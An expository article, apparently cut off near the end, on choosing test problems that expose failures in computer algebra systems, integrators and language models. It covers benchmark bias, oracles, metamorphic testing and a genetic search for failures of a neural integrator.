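# Building test problems that expose the limits of a capable software system

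## What does it mean to choose test problems that a system is likely to fail?

Adversarial problem selection means testing software with inputs chosen or constructed because the program is likely to fail on them. It is most useful for programs that already pass nearly every ordinary test. Programmers apply it to compilers, logic solvers and computer algebra systems (programs that work with formulas rather than numbers), and AI researchers apply it to language models. "Adversarial" here means that the inputs target the program's weaknesses, and it doesn't imply a malicious user.

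Symbolic integration is a convenient first example because the task is easy to state. Given a formula f, the system must find its antiderivative, a formula F whose derivative is f. Rubi (rule-based integrator) does this with a large set of rewriting rules that Albert Rich wrote for the commercial system Mathematica. According to Rubi's *Integration Test Results*, version 4.16.1 produced the optimal answer for 72,803 of the 72,944 integrals in its test suite, or 99.8%.

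Repairing all 141 remaining cases would raise Rubi's score by 0.2 points, but it would not show whether Rubi had improved on integrals outside the list. Adding new problems was far more informative. Nasser Abbasi, who regularly runs several computer algebra systems on a common set of problems, added about 13,500 integrals by other authors between the 2021 and 2022 editions of these tests. Rubi's share of solved problems fell from 99.52% to 94.21%, according to figures a reader posted in Abbasi's thread *fyi. independent CAS integration tests, summer 2023 edition now online* (2023). Both editions used the same version of Rubi. If its success rate on the old problems held steady, it solved only about two thirds of the new ones.

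### Five terms

The *system under test* is the program whose limits the tester is probing, and it can include the interface used to run that program. Abbasi runs the open-source integrator FriCAS through SageMath, which gives several algebra systems a common interface. In one file of problems, FriCAS found answers containing elliptic functions, but SageMath failed to translate them. In *FYI, CAS independent integration tests, summer 2022 edition online*, Abbasi (2022) estimated that this could have lowered FriCAS's score on that file by about 20 percentage points. The system under test was therefore FriCAS plus SageMath, and the score partly reflected SageMath's performance.

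A *seed* is a known problem from which the tester makes altered versions, for example ∫ x/(x² + 1) dx, whose answer is ½ ln(x² + 1). A *mutation* is a small change made by a rule, such as raising the power in the denominator from 2 to 4. This gives ∫ x/(x⁴ + 1) dx, whose answer is ½ arctan(x²), a different kind of function. An *oracle* is whatever decides whether an output is right. For an integrator, it could be a program that differentiates the answer and compares the result with the original integrand. The *distribution of use* is the collection of inputs the system receives in ordinary use, with their frequencies, such as every integral its users type in during a year. Neither Rubi's test suite nor Abbasi's is a sample from this distribution.

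### What the problems are for

Testers want problems for three different purposes, and a set that serves one of them well can be useless for another.

A developer looking for faults to repair needs about one failing input per fault. A thousand integrals that fail for the same reason are hardly more useful than one, and it does not matter how rarely users would enter them. Someone comparing systems needs problems that some of the systems solve and others don't, taken from sources that favour none of them. Problems that every system solves raise all the scores equally. Someone estimating how often a system fails in use needs a random sample of the problems users give it, chosen without regard to difficulty.

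Theory often can't help choose these problems, as Davenport explains in *The Rôle of Benchmarking in Symbolic Computation*. Davenport writes that the ideal paper in that field has a problem, a new algorithm, a complexity analysis (a bound on how the computation required grows with the size of the input) and preferably a few examples. This works for adding or multiplying dense polynomials, where most coefficients are non-zero and the output usually grows as the bound predicts. But practical systems mostly handle sparse polynomials, where the size of the input is a poor guide to the size of the output. For example, xⁿ − 1 and x − 1 have two terms each, but dividing the first by the second gives a quotient with n terms.

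For harder tasks, the worst-case bounds are very high but mostly irrelevant in practice. Gröbner bases, a standard tool for systems of polynomial equations, have a worst-case complexity that is doubly exponential in the number of variables, yet most of the problems people pose do not seem to belong to that class. Average-case measures don't help either. Almost all polynomials with whole-number coefficients have no factors, in the sense that the factorable share tends to zero as the permitted coefficients grow, so a factoring program given random polynomials would almost always find nothing to factor. For integration, Davenport considers the range of possible inputs too rich for any useful complexity statement, which leaves researchers with collections of examples.

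Davenport proposes copying two neighbouring fields. Researchers in SAT solving (deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula) and SMT solving (the same with arithmetic and other theories added) run annual contests on thousands of problems, many from real applications and others designed to be hard. They also use the results to compute a "virtual best solver", a hypothetical program that uses the best entrant on each problem. In the example that Davenport reproduces, Z3 solved the most problems overall, Colibri solved the most in under a second, and the virtual best solver clearly beat every entrant. The solvers were therefore failing on different problems, which a single ranking would not show.

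The case for contests is strong for testing which program finishes and how fast, but Davenport says little about wrong answers. The proposal also depends on steady upkeep, because problem collections become outdated. The factoring examples that researchers used for years are now trivial, as are many of the problems in a 1990s collection for Gröbner bases, and some of that collection's source files are lost.

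### Random, collected and adversarial problems

Waldek Hebisch, who works on FriCAS, built a random test suite for integrators by generating random functions, differentiating them and using the derivatives as problems, so that an answer always exists. In the 2022 discussion with Abbasi, Hebisch justified the suite's size of 10,335 integrals by the square-root rule of sampling, under which about 10,000 problems give an accuracy of about 1%. This is consistent with the standard error for n problems and a true success rate p, which is √(p(1 − p)/n). At n = 10,000 it is at most half a percentage point, so the usual 95% interval is at most about one point either way.

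That precision applies to the functions Hebisch's generator produces, which Hebisch openly acknowledged are odd. They are built from exponentials and logarithms, and very few involve algebraic integrals. Random functions also tend to have derivatives bulkier than themselves, and a bulky integrand contains a lot of information about its integral, which makes the problem easier. Hebisch thought problems with smaller integrands were more interesting, and that random problems should not dominate a test suite. Random sampling gives a failure rate for the population sampled, and no user's problems are drawn from this one.

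A collected suite consists of problems that people have found worth posing in textbooks, papers and bug reports. These problems are closer to human interests than generated ones, but the proportion of each kind depends on what happened to be collected.

In adversarial selection, a tester chooses problems that they suspect the program will fail. One integral in Abbasi's tests, from a textbook by Timofeev, contains the square roots of cos x sin³x, of cos³x sin x and of tan x. FriCAS stopped on it with the message "not invertible". Hebisch explained that each of these roots is, up to sign, a simple multiple of √(cos x sin x), and that FriCAS does not detect such dependence. Depending on the choices it makes, it may divide by zero, return an answer valid for one choice of signs, or combine contradictory choices into a wrong answer. A tester who knows this can write dozens of similar integrals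 with dependent roots, and FriCAS would probably fail on many of them. Those failures would help someone repair FriCAS, but they would not show how often its users run into trouble.

### Does a suite favour the tool it grew up with?

Rubi's *Integration Test Problems* describes a suite that grew alongside the program to test every aspect of it. Each entry holds an integrand, the variable, the number of steps Rubi needs and the optimal antiderivative. When Rubi gained a capability, its developers added problems to exercise it. A correspondent in the 2022 thread who signs as Martin wrote that the suite has three to five integrals for every leaf of Rubi's decision tree. This helps with maintenance because a later change that breaks a rule will show up at once. It also almost guarantees that Rubi scores near 100%, because the developers added problems to test what it could already do.

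In *Rule-based integration*, Rich, Scheibe and Abbasi (2018) offered the same suite as a test for other integrators, and its origin matters for that use. The developers kept a separate group of 1,892 problems from collections made independently of Rubi. The percentages below are calculated from counts that Rubi's developers published.

| System | Optimal, whole suite | Optimal, independent problems | Unsolved or timed out, whole suite | Unsolved or timed out, independent problems |
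|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubi 4.16.1 | 99.8% | 97.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Mathematica 11.3 | 72.9% | 83.5% | 4.5% | 2.2% |
| Maple 2018.2 | 54.1% | 78.3% | 18.9% | 9.1% |

Mathematica and Maple do better on the independent problems than on the rest of the suite, which suggests that the independent problems are easier on the whole. Rubi does worse on them. They make up 2.6% of the suite but account for 54 of Rubi's 141 deficient answers, so its rate of deficient answers on them is about 23 times its rate on the rest. Easier problems can't explain that, and the most likely explanation is that Rubi has a home advantage on the rest of the suite. Rubi still leads on the independent problems, but by about 14 points over Mathematica instead of 27.

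Part of Rubi's remaining lead may come from the oracle. An answer is "optimal" if it is as good as the stored reference answer, and Norman and Jeffrey's *Software for indefinite integration* lists compact and pleasing results among Rich's design goals for Rubi. Mathematica moves ahead of Rubi when the test is only whether a system solved the integral. On the same 1,892 problems in 2022, Abbasi counted 99.21% solved for Mathematica and 99% for Rubi.

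Abbasi calls these tests independent, but the word needs some qualification because Abbasi co-wrote the 2018 paper on Rubi, and Rubi's developers name Abbasi among the people who helped them. However, the test files and the full database of results are public, and Abbasi's own additions lowered Rubi's score. *Computer Algebra Independent Integration Tests* (Abbasi, 2025) lists the sources of the problems, which include Rubi's files, Hebisch's random derivatives, algebraic integrals from Sam Blake and problems from MIT's integration contests. Norman and Jeffrey, writing when the total had reached 106,812, accept that one can criticise the suite for bias but find it too large to ignore.

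A suite of that size still has arbitrary proportions. Algebraic and trigonometric integrals make up two thirds of Rubi's 72,944 problems, and exponentials 1.3%. A different mix would change every overall percentage. The new problems that lowered Rubi's score in 2022 coincided with a rise in FriCAS's score from 68.70% to 79.33%, which Martin attributed to Hebisch's derivatives. The added problems can't explain the whole rise, because if FriCAS had solved all of them and done no better on the old ones, it would have reached only about 73.6%. The rest must come from changes in FriCAS or the software around it, and the overall percentage doesn't separate these from the effect of the new problems.

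### Four ways to fail

Abbasi's programs record whether each attempt passed, failed, ran out of time or stopped with an error (an exception). They also give each attempt a letter grade. An answer as good as the reference gets an A, one more than twice as long as the reference gets a B, and one that uses special functions or imaginary numbers where the reference has none gets a C. Unsolved problems get an F.

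An F can therefore mean different things. A *crash* is a breakdown inside the program, such as running out of memory. A *timeout* means only that the program did not answer within the time limit, which in Abbasi's 2023 edition was three minutes for some systems and five for others. A *refusal* is an output in which the program declines the problem. FriCAS has error messages stating that its implementation is incomplete for a given case, and any integrator may return the integral unevaluated. Returning it unevaluated is correct when the integral has no closed-form answer, and Abbasi counts that as a pass.

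Some refusals come from the test set-up. Maxima, another open-source system, sometimes stops and prompts the user for more information, such as whether a parameter is positive, and Abbasi's automated script cannot supply it. This happened on 4,742 of the 85,963 integrals in the 2023 edition. Maxima scored 57.3%, and Abbasi estimated that it could have scored 62.8% if someone had answered the prompts and Maxima had then solved all of those integrals.

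A tester can spot a crash, timeout or refusal without knowing the right answer, but a *confident wrong answer* looks like a success. In 2023 Abbasi checked the antiderivatives from Mathematica, Rubi and Maple only, so for the other five systems "solved" means that the system returned a formula in time, whether or not it was correct.

For another Timofeev integral in the 2022 thread, one setting determined whether FriCAS gave an error or a wrong answer. With the setting switched on, FriCAS stopped with a division-by-zero error. By default, it returned 0, which is wrong because the integrand is not zero at x = π/2. Abbasi's tests use the setting that produces the error, so the case was recorded as a failure. With the default, it would probably have counted as solved.

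Maxima made a more plausible-looking mistake. The suite lists no antiderivative for x cos(x) cos(k/sin x)/sin²x, and only Maxima returned one, which was several lines long. Under Abbasi's rules, such an answer automatically gets an A and goes on a list for inspection. Hebisch judged it wrong and pointed out that its exponentials simplify to the constant 2. The answer then reduces to −x sin(k/sin x)/k, whose derivative is the integrand plus an extra term, −sin(k/sin x)/k. A student would make the same mistake by treating the factor x as a constant.

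Once somebody suspected that the formula was wrong, a few lines of calculus were enough to refute it. To check every answer automatically, a program would have to decide whether the difference between two expressions is zero, which Norman and Jeffrey note is undecidable in general.

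## How can a wrong output be recognised without an answer key?

Hebisch recognised Maxima's wrong integral by inspecting it, but nobody can inspect a hundred thousand integrals. Software researchers call the difficulty of telling right outputs from wrong ones the *oracle problem*. It is worst for newly invented test problems, which have no stored answers. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, covers 694 publications on the subject from 1978 to 2012. They report that researchers had spent almost four decades learning to generate test inputs automatically but had paid far less attention to checking the outputs.

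Barr and colleagues allow an oracle to give no verdict in some cases. They judge an oracle against an imagined "ground truth" that always gives the right verdict. An oracle is *sound* if everything it accepts is right, so a tester with an unsound oracle misses faults. It is *complete* if it accepts everything that is right, and an incomplete oracle wastes the tester's time on false alarms. In general, no oracle has both properties.

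A weak oracle can still be useful. The software-testing site DevelopSense gives the example of a program that returns 4.2 for the cosine of 72. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so the tester can tell the output is wrong without knowing the correct value. The same rule would accept 0.5, which is also wrong.

### Five checks and their blind spots

Some problems are much easier to check than to solve. Differentiation follows a few fixed rules and integration does not, so a tester can check an integrator's answer by differentiating it and comparing the result with the integrand. For ∫ x/(x² + 1) dx, the answer ½ ln(x² + 1) has the derivative ½ · 2x/(x² + 1), which equals the integrand. Similarly, a tester can check an equation's solution by substituting it into the equation, or a factorisation by multiplying the factors. The search for failures of a neural integrator in the next section depends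 on the differentiation check.

However, an integrator that returns the integral unevaluated also passes, because the derivative of an unevaluated integral is the integrand. An antiderivative can also pass the check and give a wrong area. For example, one antiderivative of 1/(2 + cos x) is (2/√3) arctan(tan(x/2)/√3). Its derivative is correct wherever the formula has a value, but the formula jumps at x = π. Subtracting its value at 0 from its value at 2π gives 0, but the true area between those points is 2π/√3, or about 3.63.

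*The Misfortunes of a Trio of Mathematicians Using Computer Algebra Systems* (Durán, Pérez and Varona, 2014) reports a mistake of this kind in Mathematica. For the area under the positive curve √((2t)² + (4 − 3t²)²) between 0 and 2, the program returned a complex number, about 0.88 + 1.17i. Daniel Lichtblau (2014) of Wolfram Research, which makes Mathematica, explained the cause in an online thread with the same title as the article. The program had found an antiderivative and subtracted its values at the limits, without detecting a singularity between them.

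A tester can also start from the answer and construct the problem backwards, as Hebisch did for the random test suite. Differentiating x ln x gives ln x + 1, so the tester asks for the integral of ln x + 1 and knows that x ln x is a correct reply. This method only produces problems that have an answer, so it can't expose a program that returns a false antiderivative where no closed form exists, which is probably what Maxima did. The tester also still has to check replies that differ from the stored answer, because they may be correct too. For example, ½ ln(x² + 1) and ½ ln(2x² + 2) differ by a constant, so both are antiderivatives of x/(x² + 1).

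*Differential testing* means giving the same input to several systems and treating disagreement as a sign of a possible fault. If one program counts 78,498 primes below a million and another counts 78,499, the tester knows that at least one is wrong without knowing the correct count. Compiler testers rely heavily on this method, as a later section describes. It cannot detect an error that all the systems share. Durán and colleagues give an example suggested by a reviewer, the integral of |e^(2πix) + e^(2πiy)| for x and y from 0 to 1. They report that Mathematica and Maple both return zero. The integrand is positive almost everywhere, and the correct value is 4/π, about 1.27.

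The evidence against Maple is weaker than the evidence against Mathematica. *Something To Discuss About CASes*, a post on the MaplePrimes forum, notes that the article gives only the Mathematica command and that the poster's own simple attempts in Maple failed. But programs that share a method or even code could plausibly share errors. For instance, an answer that SageMath obtained from FriCAS can't confirm FriCAS's answer.

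A tester with only one system can use a *metamorphic relation*, a rule for how outputs must relate when the input changes in a given way. T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed the idea in 1998, according to *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026). For example, sin(π − x) = sin x, so a sine program must give the same output for 1.234 and π − 1.234, up to rounding. The tester doesn't need to know the sine of 1.234. Similarly, the determinant, a single number computed from a square table of numbers (a matrix), satisfies det(AB) = det A · det B, so any two square matrices of the same size can be used to test a determinant program.

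Testing with a metamorphic relation misses any error that preserves the relation. A sine program that wrongly returns 2 sin x still satisfies sin(π − x) = sin x. The product rule for determinants, det(AB) = det A det B, does catch doubling. A program that doubles every determinant returns 2 det A det B for the product matrix, but its separate results for A and B multiply to 4 det A det B. However, a program that returns 1 for every matrix satisfies the product rule. Testers therefore need several relations that different errors would break.

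The easiest check is to repeat the same call. An exact calculation has one right answer, so if two outputs differ, at least one is wrong. Repetition misses any error that the program makes every time, and it wrongly flags programs designed to use randomness, including most language models.

### A determinant with two values

Karlin and Szegő proved in 1961 that certain determinants of orthogonal polynomials are positive whenever the matrix has an even number of rows. Durán, Pérez and Varona wanted to extend this theorem, not to test software. They had conjectures about a wider class of determinants and searched by computer for a counterexample, which would be a negative value. They set up the calculations so that only whole numbers occurred, which ruled out rounding errors.

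One of the three, working in Mathematica, found some counterexamples. Another recomputed them in Maple and found that they were not counterexamples. The three rechecked their algorithms from scratch and concluded that one of the two systems had to be wrong, but they couldn't tell which from the disagreement alone. However, the Mathematica calculations also produced "counterexamples" to the 1961 theorem, which has been proved, and gave different outputs for the same inputs.

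This convinced the trio, but their research problem was too complicated to convince anyone else, so they looked for a short procedure that would show the fault by itself. They filled a 14 × 14 matrix with random whole numbers between −99 and 99 and multiplied each column by a different power of ten, from 10¹²³ to 10¹⁴¹². Then they added a second random matrix, with entries between −999 and 999, so that the numbers would not all end in long rows of zeros. They computed the determinant of the result twice in Mathematica.

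In the published example, Mathematica returned about −3.26 × 10⁹⁷⁶⁸ and then about −8.16 × 10⁹⁷⁶⁸. The correct value is about 1.95 × 10⁹⁷⁶², so both answers had the wrong sign and were more than a million times too large in magnitude. Maple and Sage both gave the correct value, according to an earlier version of the article, *Misfortunes of a mathematicians' trio using Computer Algebra Systems* (2013).

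A tester would have caught this error without a second system by using a metamorphic relation. Multiplying a column by a power of ten multiplies the determinant by the same power, and the fourteen exponents add up to 9,733. The second random matrix is too small to change the leading digits. The correct determinant must therefore start with the same digits as the determinant of the original small-number matrix, which is easy to compute and is about 1.95 × 10²⁹. This check uses the product rule for determinants with a diagonal matrix as the second factor, and a tester could apply it to any number of random examples.

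The wrong values also differed by simple factors. In the published example, one wrong value is 2.5 times the other to every printed digit. In the online thread, Leslie Roberts reported that version 9 alternated between two wrong values for another matrix, one exactly twice the other. David Park got the correct result for that matrix, even in the faulty version, by computing the determinant of its inverse and taking the reciprocal.

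Durán and colleagues reported the fault on 7 October 2013. Wolfram Research acknowledged "a serious mistake" and forwarded the report to its developers. In version 10, released in June 2014, the trio's recipe for random matrices no longer triggered the fault. But matrices from their research still did, and the determinants again varied from one call to the next.

Lichtblau, giving a personal view and not the company's, wrote that there had been two faults. The trio's first example led the developers to a simple typo, which they corrected in version 10.0.0. The typo had hidden a deeper fault that didn't show in that example. Wolfram learned of the deeper fault in August 2014 and repaired it in version 10.0.2, after the article had appeared. The trio saw wrong determinants from version 8 onwards, whereas Lichtblau mentions only version 9. They agree that older versions were free of the fault,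 and Lichtblau attributes this to the slower and simpler method those versions used.

In the same thread, a Wolfram employee pointed to the millions of tests the company runs on every version. Those tests evidently didn't include suitable checks on very large whole numbers, or the company would have found the faults before release. The case also shows that a developer can conclude little from one failing example starting to pass.

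The trio complained that commercial algebra systems are black boxes whose code users can't examine. Demeyer, Stein and Whitcher (2016) replied in *Beyond the Black Box* that anyone can inspect the code of open-source software. They help develop SageMath, so they have an interest in the matter. Their point is still sound for finding the cause of an error, but the trio recognised the error itself without seeing any code.

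### Comparing a reference work with two algebra systems

When an answer is hard to verify by hand, Durán and colleagues recommend computing it with at least two systems. Greiner-Petter, Cohl and colleagues (2022) did something similar on a large scale in *Comparative Verification of the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions*. The Digital Library of Mathematical Functions (DLMF) is an online reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, with thousands of formulas for the special functions of mathematics and physics. The researchers translated formulas from the DLMF into Maple and Mathematica and tested whether they held there, as correct formulas should. If a formula fails, there is a problem in the DLMF, the algebra system or the testing software.

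The DLMF had 9,977 formulas at the time. The researchers' software split chains such as a = b = c into separate cases. It discarded anything it couldn't test, such as approximations and formulas with dots for omitted terms, which left 6,623 cases. A program called LaCASt then translated as many as it could from the DLMF's typesetting code.

Each algebra system first tried to simplify the difference between the two sides of a formula to zero. If this failed, it calculated both sides for up to 300 combinations of test values, mostly taken from a fixed set of ten numbers. A formula passed only if the two sides agreed to within 0.001 every time.

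| | Mathematica | Maple |
|---|---|---|
| Cases to test | 6,623 | 6,623 |
| Translated | 4,713 | 4,114 |
| Verified by simplification | 1,235 | 1,084 |
| Tested numerically | 3,474 | 2,618 |
| Verified numerically | 784 | 698 |

Each system verified about 43% of the formulas translated for it. In Mathematica's numerical tests, 1,784 formulas failed for at least one combination of values, 655 timed out and 180 stopped with an error. The published counts do not account for about 70 cases.

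Most of the 1,784 failures were false alarms, which Greiner-Petter and colleagues put down mainly to invalid test values. Many formulas hold only under conditions that the DLMF states in the surrounding text, where the software couldn't find them. Other failures came from differences in definition. The cotangent repeats every π, so the designers of an algebra system have to choose which angle its inverse, the arccotangent, returns. *Semantic Preserving Bijective Mappings for Expressions involving Special Functions* (Greiner-Petter, Schubotz and colleagues, 2018) describes how Maple and Mathematica choose differently. For −½, Maple returns about 2.03 and Mathematica about −1.11. The values differ by π, and each is correct under its system's definition.

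The researchers also tested their numerical check on the 1,235 formulas that Mathematica had already verified by simplification. It rejected 94 of them (7.6%), each for only some of the test values. For 79 of the 94, Mathematica had returned an undefined or infinite value, which suggests that the test values were invalid. Of the other 15, one was a duplicate, 12 involved values that the DLMF's text excludes, and two exposed a real fault in Mathematica. The check therefore raised few false alarms, but these formulas are probably simpler than the rest.

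False passes are harder to find. One DLMF formula equates the second derivative of f with the derivative of its first derivative. LaCASt treated f as a variable instead of a function of x, so both sides became zero and the formula, though true, passed without really being tested.

The project found errors in both the DLMF and Maple. In its earlier stages, it found a wrong sign in a DLMF formula for a Legendre function. The same error was in the printed handbook, and the editors corrected it in 2017. The DLMF had also mislabelled two other quantities as Legendre functions for ten years. Maple 2016 wrongly simplified the nth derivative of e^(z²) erfc(z) to zero, where erfc is the complementary error function from statistics. Maple's maker, Maplesoft, confirmed the defect.

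With one setting, Mathematica added a spurious logarithm to the integral of e^(−t)/t from z to infinity. It also crashed on a formula with a Laguerre polynomial when three of the inputs were 1.5, but returned the correct result when they were 3/2. Wolfram fixed the crash in 2020 and traced it to a version from 2016. A metamorphic relation would have been enough to find the crash, because a number's value doesn't depend on whether the user types it as a fraction or a decimal.

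### When the checker cannot decide

Simplification verified only about a quarter of the translated formulas. Better software would raise that share, but no software can settle every case. In 1968, Daniel Richardson proved that no program can always decide whether an expression is zero everywhere, if the expressions may contain functions such as sine, the exponential and the absolute value.

The proof encodes an unsolvable problem in an expression. No program can decide for every polynomial equation p = 0 whether it has a solution in whole numbers, a result Yuri Matiyasevich completed in 1970. Since sin²(πx) is zero exactly when x is a whole number, the expression p² + sin²(πx) + sin²(πy) + …, with one sine term for each unknown, is zero only where the unknowns are whole numbers that solve the equation.

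With suitable multipliers on the sine terms, this becomes an expression G that stays above 1 everywhere if the equation has no whole-number solution, and equals 0 somewhere if it has one. Then |G − 1| − (G − 1) is zero everywhere if there is no solution, and equals 2 somewhere if there is one. A program that could always tell whether an expression is zero everywhere could therefore tell whether any such equation has a whole-number solution, and no program can do that.

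These expressions are artificial, and simplification works for many ordinary ones. But an automatic checker needs a third verdict, "undecided", besides "equal" and "different", and the tester has to choose how to score it. Counting undecided cases as wrong penalises a system for correct answers in an unusual form, while counting them as right lets wrong answers through. Of the DLMF formulas translated for Mathematica, 26% pass if only simplification counts and 43% if numerical agreement counts too. The figure would be about 61% if formulas that timed out or stopped with an error also counted as passes. Mathematica's outputs are the same in all three calculations, so any published percentage should include the number of undecided cases.

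A numerical test can disprove a formula with a single valid input for which the two sides clearly differ, but agreement on a few inputs doesn't prove it. For example, the false formula √(x²) = x holds for every positive number but fails for every negative one. Greiner-Petter and colleagues chose ten test values away from the points where functions jump or become infinite. This reduced false alarms, but it also avoided places where systems are more likely to make mistakes. They conclude that fully trustworthy verification may not be achievable.

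### Metamorphic tests of language models

A tester can't check an answer in ordinary language by trying to simplify a difference to zero. People can label the right answers by hand, but this is expensive, and new applications often have no labelled data. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, investigated whether metamorphic relations could be used to test answers without labels. They searched 1,024 papers and collected 191 relations for 24 language tasks. Most relations require the answer to stay the same after a harmless change, such as a paraphrase or a typing error. Others require it to change, for example after someone inserts a "not".

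Cho and colleagues implemented 36 of these relations in a tool called LLMorph. They applied it to four tasks: answering questions about a text, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating how positive a text is, and naming the relation between two people or things. They ran a total of 561,267 tests across Llama 3.1 70B, Hermes 2 and a 2023 version of GPT-4.

*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) describes a typical failure by GPT-4o. The model was given a text explaining that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque, and was asked which geological features glaciers form. It correctly answered "unknown", because the text doesn't say. After the tool inserted extra spaces into the input, the model answered "cirque". A tester who knows nothing about glaciers can still see that at least one of these answers is wrong.

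On average, the models violated a relation in 18% of the tests. GPT-4 had the lowest rate, 14%, and Hermes 2 the highest, 21%. The rates varied much more between relations, from almost zero for some to 80% for one. That one swaps two entities whose relationship has a direction, such as parent and child, and requires the model to reverse the relationship. These models are two or more years old, so the rates don't describe current ones, but the findings about the method are more likely to last.

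Cho and colleagues then inspected a sample of the violations by hand and judged 62% of them to be real faults. (They give the sample size as 937 in one place and 967 in another.) They took three violations from each combination of model, task and relation, so rare kinds of violation had as much weight as common ones. The share of real faults among all violations could therefore be higher or lower than 62%. The rate of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70% across individual relations and tasks.

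Metamorphic relations are exact for numbers. Squaring x and −x must give the same result, so any difference is an error. In natural language, a relation may not hold, because a change that seems harmless may alter the meaning. This was the most common cause of false alarms. One rule introduced spelling mistakes and turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile, which a model can't fairly be expected to understand. Replacing "great" with "superb" is harmless in most questions, but it may rightly raise the score when the task is to rate how positive a film review is.

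Comparing outputs caused further false alarms. LLMorph uses a small language model to score how similar two answers are and counts them as equivalent if the score exceeds 0.8. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms arose because the score was too low when one answer was "unknown" and the other said the same thing in different words. Some questions also have several right answers. Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I, so a model that gives one answer before the change and the other afterwards has made no mistake. The comparison caused no false alarms where the model had to choose from three fixed labels.

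The four datasets came with human labels, so the researchers could see which errors the relations failed to detect. In about 27% of the tests, the model's answer to the original input was wrong according to the label but the relation still held, usually because the model made a similar mistake on the altered input. In another 10%, the original answer was wrong and the relation was violated. If the labels were correct, the metamorphic tests flagged only about a quarter of the wrong original answers, though labels in AI benchmarks are sometimes wrong, as a later section explains. In a further 11% of all tests, the original answer was right but the relation was violated. Any real fault in those tests lay in the answer to the altered input, where labels on the original inputs can't reveal it.

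Language models can give different answers to identical inputs, so some violations might be due to chance. Cho and colleagues repeated each of the 99,099 failing tests nine more times. Of these tests, 28% failed in all ten runs and 62% in at least six. They conclude that randomness is not a major concern. That seems a little optimistic, because 38% of the violations occurred in no more than half of the runs. They also didn't repeat the tests that had passed, some of which would probably have failed on another attempt.

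### A model as the judge

A tester can use a language model instead of a similarity score to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, or whether a single answer is right. LLMorph supports the first use. Terragni observes that the similarity score becomes part of the oracle. The same is true of a language model that compares outputs, so its mistakes look like mistakes of the system under test.

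A judge can also share the weaknesses of the system it judges, just as two algebra systems can share an error. In the LLMorph experiments, Hermes 2 rewrote many of the test inputs and was also one of the three models under test. Cho and colleagues acknowledge this as a possible source of bias. The published tool rewrites inputs with the model under test unless the user chooses another. If the same model also judges the answers, it may misinterpret the question the same way both times and accept a wrong answer.

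Asking the judge several times is of limited help. Barr and colleagues describe *probabilistic oracles*, whose verdicts are right with some probability. Repeated verdicts make such an oracle more reliable if it is right more than half the time on the output in question. But if a judge consistently misreads a question, ten verdicts will mostly repeat the same mistake.

False alarms become a bigger problem as the system under test improves. Suppose a judge detects 90% of wrong answers but also rejects 5% of right ones. If the system gets 200 out of 1,000 answers wrong, the judge correctly flags 180 and wrongly flags 40, so most of the flagged answers are wrong. If the system gets only 20 wrong, the judge correctly flags 18 and wrongly flags 49, so almost three quarters of the flags are false alarms. The same judge may therefore be good enough for a weak system but of little use for a strong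 one.

Terragni suggests running the same metamorphic tests after every change to a model or its instructions and checking whether the failure rate changes, which can be useful even with some false alarms. This also works with a judge model, as long as the judge stays the same. If the outputs are computer programs, a tester can often check them partly without a judge, by compiling them and running a given set of tests.

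## How are solved problems altered until the system fails?

A tester who can check answers automatically can also automate the search for failures. One method is to start with problems the system solves, change them slightly, run the system on the new versions, and base the next round of changes on the ones it gets wrong. Welleck, West and colleagues (2021) did this for integration in *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, using a program called SAGGA (Symbolic Archive Generation with Genetic Algorithms).

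The system under test was a neural network that Guillaume Lample and François Charton trained in 2019. It learned to integrate from examples, unlike Rubi, which uses hand-written rules. It reads a formula as a sequence of symbols and writes another formula, much as a translation program turns one sentence into another. It is a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, but it has only six layers. Its failure rates are therefore out of date, but the search method is still useful.

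The network looked almost perfect on Lample and Charton's own tests. It produces a ranked list of answers to each problem, and at least one of the top ten was right for 95.6%, 99.5% and 99.6% of the problems in three test sets.

### The search loop

SAGGA treats each formula as a tree. In 30 cos(39x), the top node is a multiplication with two branches, the number 30 and a cosine. Under the cosine, another multiplication joins 39 and x. A mutation replaces one node. At the end of a branch, SAGGA can put a random whole number, a multiple of x or a simple expression such as 3x² or 5/x. Further up, it can swap one operation for another or add a term, for example turning e¹ into e^(1 + 3x²). Replacing nodes keeps the formula valid, whereas changing random characters would mostly produce strings that aren't formulas.

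With the default settings, a run goes as follows:

1. Start with the seeds 1, x, x + 1 and x² + x + 1.
2. Mutate the seeds to make 1,000 altered problems.
3. Run the network on each problem, differentiate its answer and compare the result with the problem.
4. Give each problem a fitness score, which is zero if the network solved it.
5. Save the highest-scoring failures in an archive.
6. Sort the altered problems into ten clusters of similar formulas, and take the fittest from each cluster as the next seeds.
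7. Return to step 2 until the archive holds 1,000 failures.

Because the network gives a ranked list of answers, the tester has to decide how many of them to check. Let m(x) be 0 if differentiating any of the first k answers gives back the problem x, and 1 otherwise. *Fail@k* is the average of m over a set of N problems:

Fail@k = (m(x₁) + m(x₂) + … + m(x_N)) / N

Fail@1 judges the first answer alone, while Fail@10 counts a failure only if all ten answers are wrong.

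The default fitness score is m divided by the length of the problem. This favours short failures, which are easier for people to read. Welleck and colleagues also wanted failures close to problems the network had solved, and for these they used a different score:

fitness(x) = m(x) / (distance from x to the nearest solved problem)

A problem scores zero if the network solves it. Among the problems it fails to solve, those closest to a solved problem score highest. The researchers measured distance using SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific papers, which converts each formula into a list of numbers that a program can compare.

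Taking the fittest problems from each cluster keeps different kinds of formula in the search. Without the clusters, the next seeds might all be near copies of each other. For example, SAGGA found that the network fails on 119ˣ, 132ˣ and 136ˣ. These problems are short, so they score well, and mutating only them would fill the archive with versions of one fault. However, formulas that look different can still fail for the same reason, so different clusters may expose the same fault.

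The search is fast. In its default form, SAGGA collected 1,000 failures in three rounds of about four minutes each on one graphics processor.

### One failure worked by hand

The integral of k₁ cos(k₂x) is (k₁/k₂) sin(k₂x). For 30 cos(39x), the network correctly returned (10/13) sin(39x), since 30/39 = 10/13. When the constants were changed to 17 and 83, the correct integral was (17/83) sin(83x), but the network's first answer was (1/17) sin(83x).

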